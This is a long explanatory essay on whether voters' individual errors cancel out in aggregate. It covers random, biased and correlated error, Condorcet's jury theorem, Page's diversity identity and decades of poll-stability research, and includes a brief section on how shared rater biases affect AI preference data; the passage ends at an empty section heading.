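# Do Uninformed Voters' Errors Cancel Out? Random Error, Shared Bias and the Weighting of AI Preference Data

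## The claim that individual ignorance cancels out, and the reply that it does not

Most citizens of modern democracies know little about politics, and political scientists and economists have argued for decades over whether this spoils collective decisions. Much of the argument is about statistics. If ill-informed people err in no particular direction, their errors largely cancel out, and a mostly ignorant electorate can choose as a fully informed one would. The political scientists Philip Converse, Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro gave this claim, known as the miracle of aggregation, its modern form around 1990. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in 2007 that voters' errors lean the same way, so adding up the votes does not remove them. Developers of AI systems now face a similar problem because they train those systems on the judgments of many people, some of whom know more than others.

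### Three kinds of error

Random error, or noise, has no preferred direction and is independent from one person to the next. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2008), Caplan describes a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox and their average was off by one pound. With so many people guessing, the overestimates and underestimates nearly canceled out.

Systematic error, or bias, is an average error in one direction. For example, people tend to underestimate how long they will need to paint a room. A larger sample makes the average of their estimates more precise, but even with ten thousand people the average is still too low.

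Correlated error is error that people share because they rely on the same source or work under the same conditions. Suppose ten friends expect a dry Saturday because they all looked at the same forecast. Over a year, that forecast may wrongly predict rain as often as it wrongly predicts dry weather, and so have no bias. But on Saturday the ten friends will all be right or all be wrong, and asking an eleventh who saw the same forecast would add almost no information. Miller (1994), in *Individual Errors and Collective Performance*, describes this as a fall in the "effective number" of people in a group. He adds that people who influence each other may also learn from each other, so the net effect on the group's judgment is hard to predict.

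Miller, a political scientist, found both cancelling and shared errors in his own classroom. Over some twenty years he gave 127 multiple-choice tests, and for each one he invented an extra student who always gave the class's most common answer. The average real student got about 62 percent of the questions right, and the best in each class averaged 92 percent. The invented student got about 87 percent, because scattered mistakes largely cancelled. But some questions contained a tempting wrong option, and answers bunched on that option each time Miller reused the question, so the most common answer to such a question can be wrong.

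Unlike a test, an election has no answer key, so Miller counts a vote as an error if the voter would have voted differently with complete information. Under this definition, two people with opposed interests can vote for opposite candidates and both be correct.

### Why voters know so little

According to figures that Caplan collected, only about half of Americans know that every state has two senators, and only a quarter can say how long a senator serves. Over half cannot name their own member of the House of Representatives. These figures are at least two decades old, though Caplan adds that such levels had held steady since polling began. Knowledge also varies widely, with most people knowing very little and some knowing a great deal. Converse wrote in 1990 that in the distribution of political information "the mean is low and the variance high", a line that the political scientist Jennifer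 Hochschild uses as an epigraph.

The standard explanation is that voters stay uninformed because learning more isn't worth the effort, not because they are lazy or stupid. Economists call this rational ignorance. The economist Anthony Downs set out the argument in 1957, and Miller repeats it. Gathering information takes time and effort, and each further piece tends to be worth less than the one before, so even someone deciding alone stops well short of knowing everything. A voter has even less reason to continue, because everyone shares the benefit of a good election result while each voter has to do his or her own learning, and one vote almost never decides the outcome. Suppose a better government is worth $1,000 to a voter, and the chance of casting the deciding vote is one in ten million. Choosing well is then worth a hundredth of a cent, and an evening spent reading party programmes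 takes up time worth more than that.

According to Caplan, economists who accepted the idea of rational ignorance grew sceptical of government intervention, since voters who know nothing can hardly pick politicians who will intervene well. The miracle of aggregation threatened that inference, because it meant people could fully accept that voters were ignorant and still defend democracy. The two sides disagree about which way voters will err, which rational ignorance leaves open because it describes only how little they know.

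### Answers that change almost at random

The best evidence that much of the public's error is noise came from Converse's *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), decades before anyone used that evidence to argue that errors cancel out. Converse used a study that asked the same Americans the same policy questions about every two years over four years. On a typical question, only about 65% took the same side in two consecutive interviews, when 50% would have done so by chance. He had no matching panel of politicians, but he guessed from roll-call votes that 90% of congressmen would have held their position.

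Converse used three rounds of interviews to check whether unstable answers just meant that people were changing their minds. If opinions drift, a person's answers four years apart should agree less than answers two years apart. But answers in the first interview predicted those in the third as well as answers in the second did. He concluded that the only plausible simple model that fitted this pattern was one he called "black and white", in which one group holds a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random every time. For the typical question, the model would imply that six people in twenty have a settled view and fourteen are guessing, seven of whom take the same side twice by luck.

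The fit was almost perfect on one question, about whether government or private business should supply things like housing and electric power. Converse had picked it as the most likely to fit because the matter was remote from most people's lives and little had happened to change anyone's mind. Fewer than one in five citizens had a real opinion on it. His other questions fitted less well, which he attributed to a small third group who had genuinely changed sides. Political scientists use Converse's term "non-attitudes" for the random answers, which have no settled opinion behind them.

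Critics argued instead that people do have stable views, which vague survey questions measure badly. Converse had anticipated this objection. He found that respondents who had spontaneously shown concern about an issue elsewhere in their interviews gave much steadier answers to the same questions. If the questions work for interested people, they cannot be wholly to blame for the instability of everyone else's answers. This is a fair reply, but it does not settle how much of the instability comes from each cause. *Measuring Issue Preferences*, which went online in 2017 but looks back on only about twenty years of the debate, attributes the stalemate partly to the data, because three rounds of interviews contain too little information to test the two models properly. Hill (2001), in *An Extension and Test of Converse's "Black-and-White" Model of Response Stability*, added a group that changes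 its mind for good reasons, so that researchers could estimate the size of each group.

The choice between these readings matters less for the miracle of aggregation than one might expect. Empty opinions and poor measurement both produce noise, and noise from either source cancels out as long as it is not biased in one direction.

### From noisy individuals to a sensible public

Before attacking the optimistic argument, Caplan explains it with an electorate in which 99 percent of voters know nothing and vote by coin toss. With enough voters, each of two candidates gets about 49.5 percent of the vote from the coin-tossers, and the well-informed 1 percent decide the election. Caplan grants that this reasoning is sound if the ignorant vote at random. The random votes don't change the winner, but they do shrink the margin. If the informed voters split 60 to 40, the overall result is 50.1 to 49.9.

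Page and Shapiro (1988) applied the logic to opinion polls in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, a paper that preceded their 1992 book *The Rational Public*. They proposed that when a pollster adds up many people's answers, measurement errors cancel, and so do passing changes of mind, because different people change in opposite directions. The total then reflects the more lasting tendency of opinion. They supported this with polls that repeated the same questions over half a century. They also noted that the totals often show lopsided majorities, which a public answering entirely at random would not produce. By 1992 they called collective opinion "stable (though not immovable), meaningful, and indeed rational", as quoted by Althaus in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*. Althaus observes that, by their reasoning, the public's collective view of how many missiles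 nuclear deterrence needs should be as sound as its view of prayer in schools.

Both camps cite Converse, so his position is easy to misread. His 1990 essay used much the same statistical logic as Page and Shapiro, close enough that Althaus treats the two as a single theory of "collective rationality". Converse did not have to retract his 1964 model to do this, because its two groups, one steady and one random, are what the cancelling argument requires. In 1964, however, he drew a bleaker conclusion, that large parts of the electorate have no meaningful beliefs even on issues that elites fight over for years. In his later, guarded endorsement, he accepted evidence that aggregation improves the apparent quality of the electorate's response, which is a weaker claim than that an ignorant electorate chooses as an informed one would. Others went further. Althaus (2003), in *The Power of Noise*,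 quotes the political scientists Robert Erikson, Michael MacKuen and James Stimson, who accepted the gloomy view of individual voters but still held that the more capable citizens dominate in the aggregate.

Page and Shapiro also thought the public could make shared errors. In their 1988 paper they warned that officials and the media sometimes mislead people, above all about foreign affairs, and they suspected that American news had a nationalistic slant and favoured whoever held office. They also argued that people with little information can form reasonable opinions by taking cues from leaders and groups they trust. That may well be so, but it is in tension with the cancelling argument, because people who take the same cue no longer form their opinions independently and will make the same error if the cue is wrong.

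When Althaus surveyed the field in 2003, social scientists widely accepted the theory but had little direct evidence that combining people's opinions produces something better than the individual opinions.

### Caplan's reply

In the lecture notes *Systematic Bias Versus the Miracle of Aggregation*, Caplan disputes the assumption that errors are random, not the arithmetic that follows from it. Economists had a professional reason to make that assumption, because under their usual definition of rationality, known as rational expectations, a rational person makes no systematic mistakes. Caplan objects that calling systematic errors irrational is no evidence that they are rare.

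His standard case is trade. Suppose voters misjudge the effects of tariffs at random. Some who would prefer the results of free trade vote for tariffs by mistake, about as many make the opposite mistake, and the policy that informed voters would have picked still wins. Now suppose voters generally overrate the benefits of tariffs. Many who would prefer the results of free trade vote against it, and few make the opposite mistake. Because politicians compete for the votes people actually cast, the winning tariff is higher than the typical voter would want if they understood its effects.

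Caplan first looked for evidence of shared bias in people's errors about simple facts. His Cato Unbound essay *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006), which shares its title with the book, cites a national survey in which 41 percent of Americans placed foreign aid among the two largest areas of the federal budget. Only 14 percent placed Social Security there, although it is vastly bigger. Random guessing would have spread the wrong answers across the whole budget, but they clustered, as the answers of Miller's students did on the tempting option. A mistake about budget shares need not lead to a bad policy, however, and most important political questions can't be settled by looking up a figure. For those questions, Caplan used a 1996 survey to compare the public's views with those of professional economists, and found large differences in consistent directions.

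He also thought that rational ignorance failed to explain why many people who haven't studied immigration hold firm opinions about it and grow angry when contradicted. Someone who has sensibly chosen not to study the subject ought to have no opinion about it.

Caplan conceded one limit in a footnote to *Majorities Against Utility* (2008). Any bias shifts the outcome when the choice is a matter of degree, such as the height of a tariff, but a slight bias may not change a yes-or-no decision. Voters who are a little too hawkish will still reject a war if peace is clearly the better option. So a finding of bias does not by itself show that an electorate chose badly, because that also depends on how large the bias is compared with the margin that would otherwise have decided the vote.

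In the electorate of 99 coin-tossers and one informed voter, that margin is tiny. If the 99 lean only slightly against the better candidate, by 51 to 49 percent, that candidate loses by about 50.5 to 49.5 percent even with the informed voter's support. The optimistic argument can hold at almost any level of ignorance, but the more ignorance there is, the less bias it takes to make the argument fail.

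### Raters and preference data

Companies that build AI systems such as chatbots also combine the judgments of many people. They collect preference data, which are records of which of two or more AI responses a person judged better. The raters who supply these judgments include paid contractors, specialists in fields such as medicine or programming, and sometimes ordinary users who pick the answer they like more. A developer uses the records to train a reward model, which predicts which responses people will prefer, and then uses the reward model to train another model. Raters differ in skill and care, so a developer may want to give some judgments less weight. Whether that helps depends on how the weaker raters go wrong. If they click carelessly, their errors are random, and enough other judgments will outweigh them. If they share a taste for long or confident answers regardless of whether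 the answers are correct, adding more raters like them will strengthen that preference in the reward model. The raters the developer considers competent may also share a taste of their own.

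## When errors cancel and when they add up

Suppose n people each guess the weight of an ox, and someone takes the plain average, counting every guess equally. Each guess misses the true weight by the sum of two amounts. One is the bias b, which is the same for everybody. The other is noise, which averages zero and has variance s², so that its typical size is s. If each person's noise is independent of everyone else's, the expected squared error of the average guess is

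b² + s²/n

Averaging leaves the bias b unchanged because the sum of n guesses contains it n times, and the sum is then divided by n. The noise shrinks because independent errors partly offset each other. The variance of their sum is only ns², and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves s²/n.

If people guess 10 kilograms too low on average and s is 50 kilograms, a single guess is typically off by 51 kilograms, the average of 25 guesses by 14, and the average of 2,500 guesses by just over 10. Adding another million guesses would reduce the last figure by about 50 grams. Someone who knew that such guesses are 10 kilograms too low on average could remove nearly all of the remaining error by adding 10 kilograms to the result.

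Now let the noise of any two people have correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The expected squared error becomes

b² + s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

As the crowd grows, the part divided by n shrinks toward zero, but s²r stays. Even with a weak correlation of r = 0.1, a thousand people reduce noise only about as well as ten independent people would, and no crowd, however large, does better than ten. Miller described this as a fall in the "effective number" of people.

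On any single question, correlated error does the same harm as bias, so no one can tell from the votes in one election whether either affected the result, or which one did.

### One informed voter in a hundred

In an election the average is a vote share, and the winner depends only on whether that share is above or below 50 percent. Caplan points out in his Cato Unbound essay that if everyone votes at random and one candidate is the Unabomber, who mailed bombs to his victims, the Unabomber wins half the time. Caplan's 1 percent of informed voters should be enough to make him lose.

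That holds only if the electorate is large. Voters who choose at random rarely split evenly, so they give one candidate an accidental lead. If 100 of a town's 10,000 voters are informed and split 60 to 40, they give their favourite a lead of 20 votes. The accidental lead is typically about 100, so the favourite loses about 42 percent of the time. With a million voters, and the same share informed and split the same way, the informed lead is 2,000 and the accidental one about 1,000, so the favourite loses about 2 percent of the time. With 100 million voters the risk is practically zero.

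A larger electorate gives no such protection when uninformed voters lean towards the worse candidate. Suppose one voter in 100 is informed, and all the informed voters support the better candidate, giving her a lead of one vote per 100. That lead disappears if just one of the other 99 reliably votes against her, perhaps because of a false rumour, while the remaining 98 toss coins. The uninformed vote then splits 50.51% to 49.49% against her. If it moves more than about 0.51 percentage points from an even split, she loses despite the support of every informed voter. If the informed voters split only 60 to 40 in her favour, their lead is 0.2 votes per 100, and a lean of about 0.10 points cancels it.

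Uninformed voters cancel out the informed vote when their support for the worse candidate exceeds 50% by (p − 50) × i/(1 − i) percentage points, where i is the informed share of the electorate and p is the percentage of informed voters who back the better candidate.

| Informed share of voters | Lean that cancels a unanimous informed vote | Lean that cancels a 60–40 informed vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.51 points | 0.10 points |
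| 10% | 5.6 points | 1.1 points |
| 30% | 21.4 points | 4.3 points |

The top row also shows why the extreme version of the argument is nearly impossible to check. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, some thirty times the lean that would defeat a 60–40 informed vote. The miracle of aggregation is much easier to defend, though less surprising, when a third of voters are informed.

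### What noise does to a percentage

Random answers can distort a poll even when they do not change the winner. Suppose 80 percent of people support a policy and the rest oppose it, but half of each group answers at random. In every hundred people, 40 of the 80 supporters answer at random, and 20 of those say no. Ten of the 20 opponents also answer at random, and 5 of those say yes. The poll therefore shows 65 percent support instead of 80.

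The mistakes do not cancel here because supporters outnumber opponents and so make more of them. If a share q of answers is random, the poll will show (1 − q) times the true percentage plus q times 50. Random individual answers therefore bias the percentage towards 50, and a bigger sample does not reduce that bias. In Converse's black-and-white model, 70 percent of people guess on a typical question, so 80 percent support would appear as 59 percent. A government might conclude that the public is divided and drop a policy that most people with a view on it wanted.

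Page and Shapiro pointed to lopsided majorities as evidence that people were not all tossing coins. The same arithmetic gives the largest share who could have been answering at random. If 80 percent of respondents give the same answer, at most 40 percent of the answers can be coin tosses, and that would require everyone else to give the majority answer.

Althaus was concerned with who produces the noise in polls as well as how much of it there is. He argues that polls can reflect the opinions of some groups more than others because some kinds of people know more about politics.

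Random errors can reverse a poll's majority when one group makes more of them than another. In an invented example, poorer people make up 60 percent of a population, and 80 percent of them want a new benefit. Richer people make up the other 40 percent, and 20 percent of them want it. True support is therefore 56 percent. Half of the poorer group's answers and a tenth of the richer group's are random, split evenly between yes and no. Measured support falls to 65 percent in the poorer group and rises to 23 percent in the richer group. The poll therefore shows 48 percent support overall, turning a majority in favour into a majority against.

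So random errors cancel only if noise is also about equally common on both sides. Caplan's example depends on the same condition in another form. The coin-tossers' votes cancel, so the informed 1 percent decide the election. The result matches what a fully informed electorate would choose only if that 1 percent wants what everyone else would want with the same knowledge. If the informed are mostly rich, the election may deliver what informed rich people want. Measuring how far real polls and votes depart from informed ones requires survey data.

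### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published a much older argument for trusting majorities in 1785. In it, voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability, above one half, of choosing correctly, independently of the others. The chance that the majority is right then rises as the group grows (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

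A majority of 10,001 voters is right about 98 percent of the time if each voter is right 51 percent of the time, but only about 2 percent of the time if each is right 49 percent of the time. Later mathematicians showed that a huge group can be nearly always right even if its voters are not equally competent, as long as they are competent enough on average. Caplan's electorate barely meets this condition. One voter in a hundred is always right and the other 99 are right half the time, so the average is 50.5 percent. If those 99 lean 0.51 points toward the wrong answer, the average falls to 50 percent.

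Secret ballots stop people from copying each other's votes, but they don't guarantee that the votes are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* entry notes that people who never meet may still have read the same evidence or learned the same way of thinking. If one juror errs, it is more likely that the evidence was misleading, and therefore more likely that the other jurors erred too.

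One repair is to apply the theorem separately to each set of circumstances, since jurors' errors may be independent once the shared evidence is fixed. But the theorem also assumes that each juror is right more than half the time, and that can fail in some circumstances. Suppose that in seven trials out of ten the evidence points to the truth and each juror is right 60 percent of the time. In the other three it misleads, and each juror is right 40 percent of the time. Over all trials a juror is right 54 percent of the time, which meets the competence assumption, but the errors are not independent. Within each kind of trial the errors can be independent, but in the misleading trials the jurors do not meet the competence assumption. The philosopher Franz Dietrich argued in 2008 that the two assumptions are almost never justified together in realistic problems.

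Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann later proved a version that requires only that jurors face helpful evidence more often than equally misleading evidence. Larger groups still do better, but they do not become infallible. In the example, a huge jury is right in the seven trials with good evidence and wrong in the other three. Its 70 percent accuracy is well above the single juror's 54 percent but well below the near-certainty that Condorcet's theorem would predict.

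Some real groups behave roughly as these theorems predict. Caplan's Cato Unbound essay mentions that the studio audience's most popular answer on the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire* was right 91 percent of the time. Miller turned data from the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey, into two-choice tests of where candidates stood on political issues, and again found that the group did better than its members. But quiz questions and candidates' positions have answers that someone can look up. Whether a tariff will make a country richer is harder to check, and some political choices may have no correct answer at all. The jury theorems apply to a vote only if one option really is better by some standard that exists before anyone votes. In a presidential election, it may be unclear whether the question is who would best serve the public good or who would best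 satisfy citizens' preferences.

### The diversity identity

The social scientist Scott Page popularised a different result, which holds for any set of numerical guesses, independent or not. The squared error of the average guess equals the average squared error of the individual guesses minus their diversity, which is the average squared distance between each guess and the average guess.

Three people guess how long a bus journey will take. They say 45, 60 and 90 minutes, and the true time is 60. Their squared errors are 225, 0 and 900, which average 375. Their mean guess is 65, and the squared distances from it are 400, 25 and 625, which average 350. By the identity, the squared error of the mean guess is 375 − 350 = 25, which matches its error of 5 minutes. The group did much better than its typical member. The identity means that the group's squared error can never exceed its members'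 average squared error, but the best member can still beat the group, as the person who said 60 did here.

Suppose all three had guessed 30 minutes higher, at 75, 90 and 120. The spread between them is the same, so diversity is still 350. But the average squared error is now 1,575 and the group's squared error is 1,225, so the group is 35 minutes out. Diversity removes the same amount as before and leaves almost all of the shared overestimate. This agrees with the first formula. For n independent guesses, the expected individual squared error is b² + s² and the expected diversity is s²(1 − 1/n), which does not include bias. Subtracting the second from the first gives b² + s²/n. Correlated noise reduces diversity, so there is less to subtract.

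Under the identity, a group's error can grow even as its diversity rises, because individual errors can rise faster. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, quotes the political theorist Hélène Landemore as writing that one more unit of diversity reduces a group's error just as much as one more unit of average ability. That would be true if diversity could rise while individual errors stayed the same, but Romaniega objects that the two usually move together. In the bus example, if the passenger who guessed 90 says 120 instead, diversity triples from 350 to 1,050. The average individual error rises even more, from 375 to 1,275, so the group's squared error grows from 25 to 225.

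### Landemore's argument and Brennan's objection

Landemore uses Page's work in a larger argument that democracy can be expected to make better decisions than rule by a few, even if the few are more able. In the passages that Romaniega quotes, she models democracy as open deliberation among equals followed by a majority vote. Nobody can predict which problems a country will face over the coming decades, so nobody can say beforehand whose way of thinking will be useful. Including everyone brings in the widest range of perspectives, which she holds matters more to a group's success than the ability of its members.

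She relies mainly on a theorem by Lu Hong and Page known as "diversity trumps ability". An example adapted from one of Romaniega's illustrates it. Suppose a plan can be poor, fair, good or the best possible. Ana can turn a poor plan into a fair one and a good plan into the best one, but she cannot improve a fair plan. Ben can only turn a fair plan into a good one. Ana is the better problem-solver on average, but five people who think like her would get stuck on a fair plan. Ana and Ben, taking turns, reach the best plan from any starting point.

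Romaniega objects that the theorem's assumptions nearly guarantee its conclusion. The theorem compares a mixed team with a team of the best performers, but it assumes that the best team consists of copies of one person, who achieve no more together than alone. It also assumes that nobody ever makes a plan worse and that everyone agrees which of two plans is better. Romaniega does not deny that diversity helps groups. People who excel at something often do share the same training and its blind spots, but a theorem that treats them as identical cannot show how often a mixed group would beat them.

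The assumption that everyone agrees which plan is better seems the most doubtful one for politics. It is reasonable for logic puzzles, because many people who can't solve one alone accept the answer once someone explains it. By contrast, Caplan's Cato Unbound essay reports that economics students need hours of instruction to accept the case for free trade, and that many return to their old opinions after the final exam. This is a teacher's impression, not a measurement, but if it is typical, voters who deliberate could pass over a better plan even after someone had proposed it.

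In "You Can't Answer that Question a Priori", the philosopher Jason Brennan objected more generally that Landemore can't establish a priori how smart democracy is. A theorem can establish what would follow if voters met certain conditions, but only evidence can show whether they do. In *Let's Keep Democracy*, Brennan allows that Landemore's theorems would explain how unreliable voters reach good decisions "if applicable to real-life democracy", but gives reasons to doubt that they are. Around the Brexit referendum, for example, Britons vastly overestimated the number of EU immigrants in the country and the amount of Chinese investment, and greatly underestimated investment from the EU. Voters tend to make errors like these in the same direction, so in Page's identity the errors raise the average individual error without adding any diversity to offset it.

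Brennan keeps to this rule even when breaking it would help his case. He believes that typical voters are right less than half the time, in which case Condorcet's theorem would predict that large electorates nearly always choose badly. He doesn't use this prediction against democracy, because he regards the theorem as a mathematical curiosity whichever side it supports.

Landemore concedes part of the point. She calls her argument "entirely deductive" and says that, even if it fails to describe actual democracies, it can serve as a benchmark for diagnosing and reforming them. The benchmark has some use because it encourages reformers to include people who think differently from those already making decisions. One reform she draws from it is replacing elected representatives with randomly selected ones. But Brennan's objection also applies to this reform. Randomly chosen citizens would do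 better only if their errors differed, and if most of the population holds the same mistaken belief, most of a random sample will hold it too.

Landemore has since turned to real cases, including Iceland's attempt to rewrite its constitution. A group of seven government experts and a body of twenty-five lay citizens, who drew partly on suggestions from the wider public, each proposed a provision on religious freedom. Brennan agrees with Landemore that the citizens' version was better, but he doubts that much follows from it. The citizens could borrow from hundreds of existing constitutions, and Iceland is small and highly educated, with unusually high trust between citizens. In any case, one comparison of two drafts could hardly settle the matter. Brennan and Landemore (2022) continued the argument at book length in *Debating Democracy*. In her *Response to Brennan* there, Landemore turns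 his own complaint against him, saying that his proposal to give some citizens' votes more weight ignores the evidence from existing experiments in citizen deliberation.

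## What fifty years of repeated polls show

If random errors cancel out, the percentage of people who favour a policy should hold fairly steady even while many individuals change their answers. Page and Shapiro looked for this steadiness in American polls from 1935 to the late 1980s. They compared only the overall percentages on questions that pollsters had repeated in identical wording.

They found 1,128 such questions about policy. On 58 percent of them, opinion moved by less than 6 percentage points, the threshold they used to rule out sampling error. The rest showed 556 significant changes, since opinion could change more than once on a question that pollsters asked many times. About 44 percent of these changes were smaller than 10 points. Only 13 percent were as large as 20 or 30 points, and those usually took many years.

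Page and Shapiro also counted reversals, to distinguish fickleness from slow drift. They defined a fluctuation as at least two significant changes in opposite directions within two years, or at least three within four years. Of the 173 questions that pollsters had asked often enough to reveal a fluctuation, 31 (18 percent) showed one.

In *What Moves Public Opinion?*, Page, Shapiro and Dempsey examined 80 questions that pollsters had repeated after about three months on average. The first result accounted for more than 85 percent of the variation in the second. This is weaker evidence of stable opinion than it sounds, because the variation is between questions and some policies are far more popular than others. If one policy has 80 percent support and another has 20, a shift of 6 points in each hardly affects how well the first poll predicts the second. Opinion shifted by at least 6 points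 on nearly half of the 80 questions.

### The six-point rule

Barabas objected in *Reassessing Public Opinion Stability* that the six-point threshold ignored each poll's sample size and how evenly opinion was split. Six points is about right for an evenly split poll of 1,000 people. With 2,000 or more, a shift of four or five points is too large to attribute to chance, and when opinion splits 90 to 10, even a two-point shift can be. When he applied the exact test to part of Page and Shapiro's data and to other published trends, he found change in many cases that had been counted as stable.

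The 58 percent therefore depends partly on the size of the polls. With enough respondents, a researcher could detect a change of half a point, and hardly any question would count as stable. The figure also depends on the time between polls. Smith's *Is There Real Opinion Change?* examined trends from the General Social Survey, an academic survey that began in 1972. Of 137 questions followed for an average of 15 years, 34 percent showed no significant change. In a related set of 455 trends, some going back to 1936, only 10 percent showed no significant change.

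But most of the changes were slow. Where opinion moved at a roughly steady rate, it moved little more than one point a year. Barabas's correction does not affect this finding, because a shift of four points is small whether or not it is statistically significant. It is safer to say that American opinion usually moves slowly than that it stands still.

Belanger and Petry (2005), in *The Rational Public?*, repeated the exercise with sixty years of Canadian polls, ending in 2001, and found opinion there about as stable as in the United States. Canadian governments act ahead of public opinion more often than American ones do, so Belanger and Petry argued that steady totals reflect "collective complacency" as much as good judgment. They also found that opinion is steadier on prominent issues, as Page and Shapiro's theory predicts, but showed that this can also be explained without assuming a rational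 public.

### Changes that follow the news

Page and Shapiro also claimed that when collective opinion changes, it changes sensibly. Support for legal abortion grew as more women took jobs outside the home and as reports spread of birth defects caused by rubella and the drug thalidomide. In recessions, fewer Americans wanted to spend money on the space programme. Page and Shapiro examined each of the 556 significant changes and could explain all but a very few by events or gradual changes in society.

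They admitted that such patterns are hard to count. A researcher who already knows both the shift and the year's headlines can also usually find an explanation that fits. Smith went through the 36 largest shifts in the General Social Survey and found a cause for all but two. He attributed one of them, a 14-point rise in confidence in organised religion between early 1990 and early 1991, to victory in the Gulf War, but conceded that this connection was less obvious than the war's effect on confidence in the military.

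Page and colleagues devised a better test with their 80 questions. Their assistants coded the television news broadcast before and between each pair of polls, without knowing how opinion had moved. They recorded the source of each relevant statement or action and whether it favoured the policy. The news accounted for a large share of the changes in opinion. Network commentators and experts moved the public strongly towards their own positions, and popular presidents tended to do the same. Unpopular presidents had no such effect, and interest groups tended to push opinion away from their positions.

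So the public distinguished between sources, and it seems to have discounted those with an obvious stake. This does not show that the sources it trusted were right. The coders had also judged how truthful the news was, but Page and colleagues did not use those judgments in the paper. They suggested that the commentators' influence might reflect a consensus in the country or among its elites, or the biases of the media.

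### The public as a thermostat

A household thermostat calls for more heat when a room is too cold and stops when the room is warm enough. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, proposed that the public treats government spending in the same way. Let D be the level of spending people desire and A the actual level. Pollsters rarely ask for D, which few people could put into dollars. They ask whether the government is spending too much or too little, and the answer depends on the gap:

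R = D − A

Here R is the public's appetite for more spending. If the government spends more and people's desires stay the same, R should fall.

Wlezien measured R from 1977 to 1991 as the percentage answering "too little" minus the percentage answering "too much". He could not observe D, so he used stand-ins, such as Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union for defence. Other things being equal, each 1 percent that Congress added to the defence budget after inflation lowered net support for further increases by 2.7 points. This was a strong response, but the estimate rests on only fifteen yearly observations.

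The response to social spending was one-fifteenth as strong, at 0.18 points, and less specific. People reacted to the total for education, health, welfare, cities and the environment, but not reliably to what Congress gave each programme, with a partial exception for welfare. They apparently noticed that the government was spending more on social programmes without noticing which ones.

This is probably the best evidence that aggregation is useful. Few citizens could quote the defence budget, yet aggregate opinion responds to it. One plausible reason is that most people pick up a vague impression that defence spending has risen, and their individual mistakes about it largely cancel, leaving the part they got right. In the Niskanen Center's podcast interview *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Wlezien and his collaborator Stuart Soroka explained that newspapers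 and television give a good signal of which way policy is heading. They found that the public as a whole responds to this signal, not just the best-informed people.

James Stimson showed in 1991 that when Americans become more liberal on one issue, they usually become more liberal on many others. He called this common movement the policy "mood". The average of Wlezien's five social-spending series follows Stimson's measure closely, with a correlation of 0.97. Some issues do not fit the pattern, and Stimson found that opinion on abortion was largely unrelated to the rest.

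Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin (2025) studied the causes of this common movement in *What moves (spending) mood?*, using American data on education, health, welfare and the environment from 1973 to 2019. The four series moved together only loosely, with an average correlation of 0.55. People wanted more social spending when the economy grew and less when total social spending rose. An extra $100 billion, in 2012 dollars, lowered net support by about two points that year. As in the older data, people seemed to react more to the total than to the budget for each area. For education, the researchers found no reliable response.

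They also found that, at the same level of spending, net support for social spending was about three points lower under Democratic presidents than under Republican ones. Wlezien had found no such effect in 1995. People may be reacting to new laws that budget figures miss. Or they may assume that a Democratic president means more spending, in which case some of their apparent attention to policy is a guess based on party.

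The thermostat model also doesn't work everywhere. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, a 2021 book by Atkinson, Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner, limits it to issues on which the parties disagree. On issues such as changing social values, opinion follows long trends instead. The model can fail even on partisan issues. Support for the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, kept growing during Joe Biden's presidency and reached record levels by the end of 2024, according to polling data collected by Good Authority, a political science website. Under a simple thermostat model, it should have fallen. The desired level D may have risen, but defenders can always offer that explanation because nobody observes D directly.

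### Steady totals and unsteady people

In 1992, the year Page and Shapiro published their book, the political scientist John Zaller drew nearly the opposite conclusion from surveys of individuals. He wrote that people's answers varied randomly from one interview to the next, and that "entirely trivial changes" in a questionnaire could easily produce large shifts in the overall results. In *Is Public Opinion Stable?*, Druckman and Leeper (2011) tried to explain how both claims could be true.

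The claims about wording conflict less than they seem. To measure change, Page and Shapiro sensibly compared only identical questions, so they could not have found the shifts Zaller described. Two wordings of a question might produce steady support of 60 and 45 percent for decades, and both series would count as evidence of stable opinion, although only one would show majority support.

Druckman and Leeper give three reasons why individuals look less stable than totals, one of which is measurement error. A person whose view falls between two points on a scale may choose the higher one today and the lower one next month, and across many people such slips cancel. Converse's critics had long argued that much of what he called non-attitudes was error of this kind. Freeze and Montgomery (2015) support this view in *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*. They analysed surveys from the 1970s,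 1990s and 2010s in which the same people were interviewed repeatedly, and found surprisingly stable individual preferences once they allowed for measurement error.

Pollsters also repeat questions about issues in the news, such as taxes and defence, on which people have had time to form firm opinions, while experimenters who want to see opinions change pick subjects such as the regulation of hog farms. Page and Shapiro's collection of polls therefore probably overstates how stable opinion is across all the issues a government decides.

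The remaining reason is that people outside the laboratory hear competing messages. Druckman and Leeper illustrate this with an experiment that Druckman and Dennis Chong ran in December 2009. About 1,300 Americans rated their support for the Patriot Act from 1 to 7. The law had expanded the government's surveillance powers after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Before giving their rating, some participants read that the law helped prevent terrorism, some read that it weakened civil liberties, and others read both arguments or neither. About ten days later they rated it again, some after reading a new argument. The researchers also used a standard psychological technique to make some participants form firm opinions and others weak ones.

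People with weak opinions moved towards whichever argument they had just read, and drifted back if they read nothing new. Yet the average rating of all 575 of them was 4.40 the first time and 4.38 the second. Their shifts cancelled out because the researchers distributed the two arguments about equally. The New York Times used both arguments almost equally often between 2001 and 2005, which may help explain why national support for the law changed so little.

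This cancelling is different from that among Caplan's coin-tossing voters. The participants were responding to what they read, and the average did not change because the messages were balanced. If everyone had read the same second message, the average would have moved in its direction.

People with firm opinions hardly changed them, even when they read an opposing argument, but they didn't weigh that argument fairly. They rated the terrorism argument 5.05 out of 7 for effectiveness when they read it first, and 4.29 when they read it after the civil-liberties argument. Whichever side they read first had the advantage. Druckman and Leeper conclude that stable opinions are not necessarily better ones, and their result counts against treating stability as a sign of careful thought.

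### Why a constant bias would look the same

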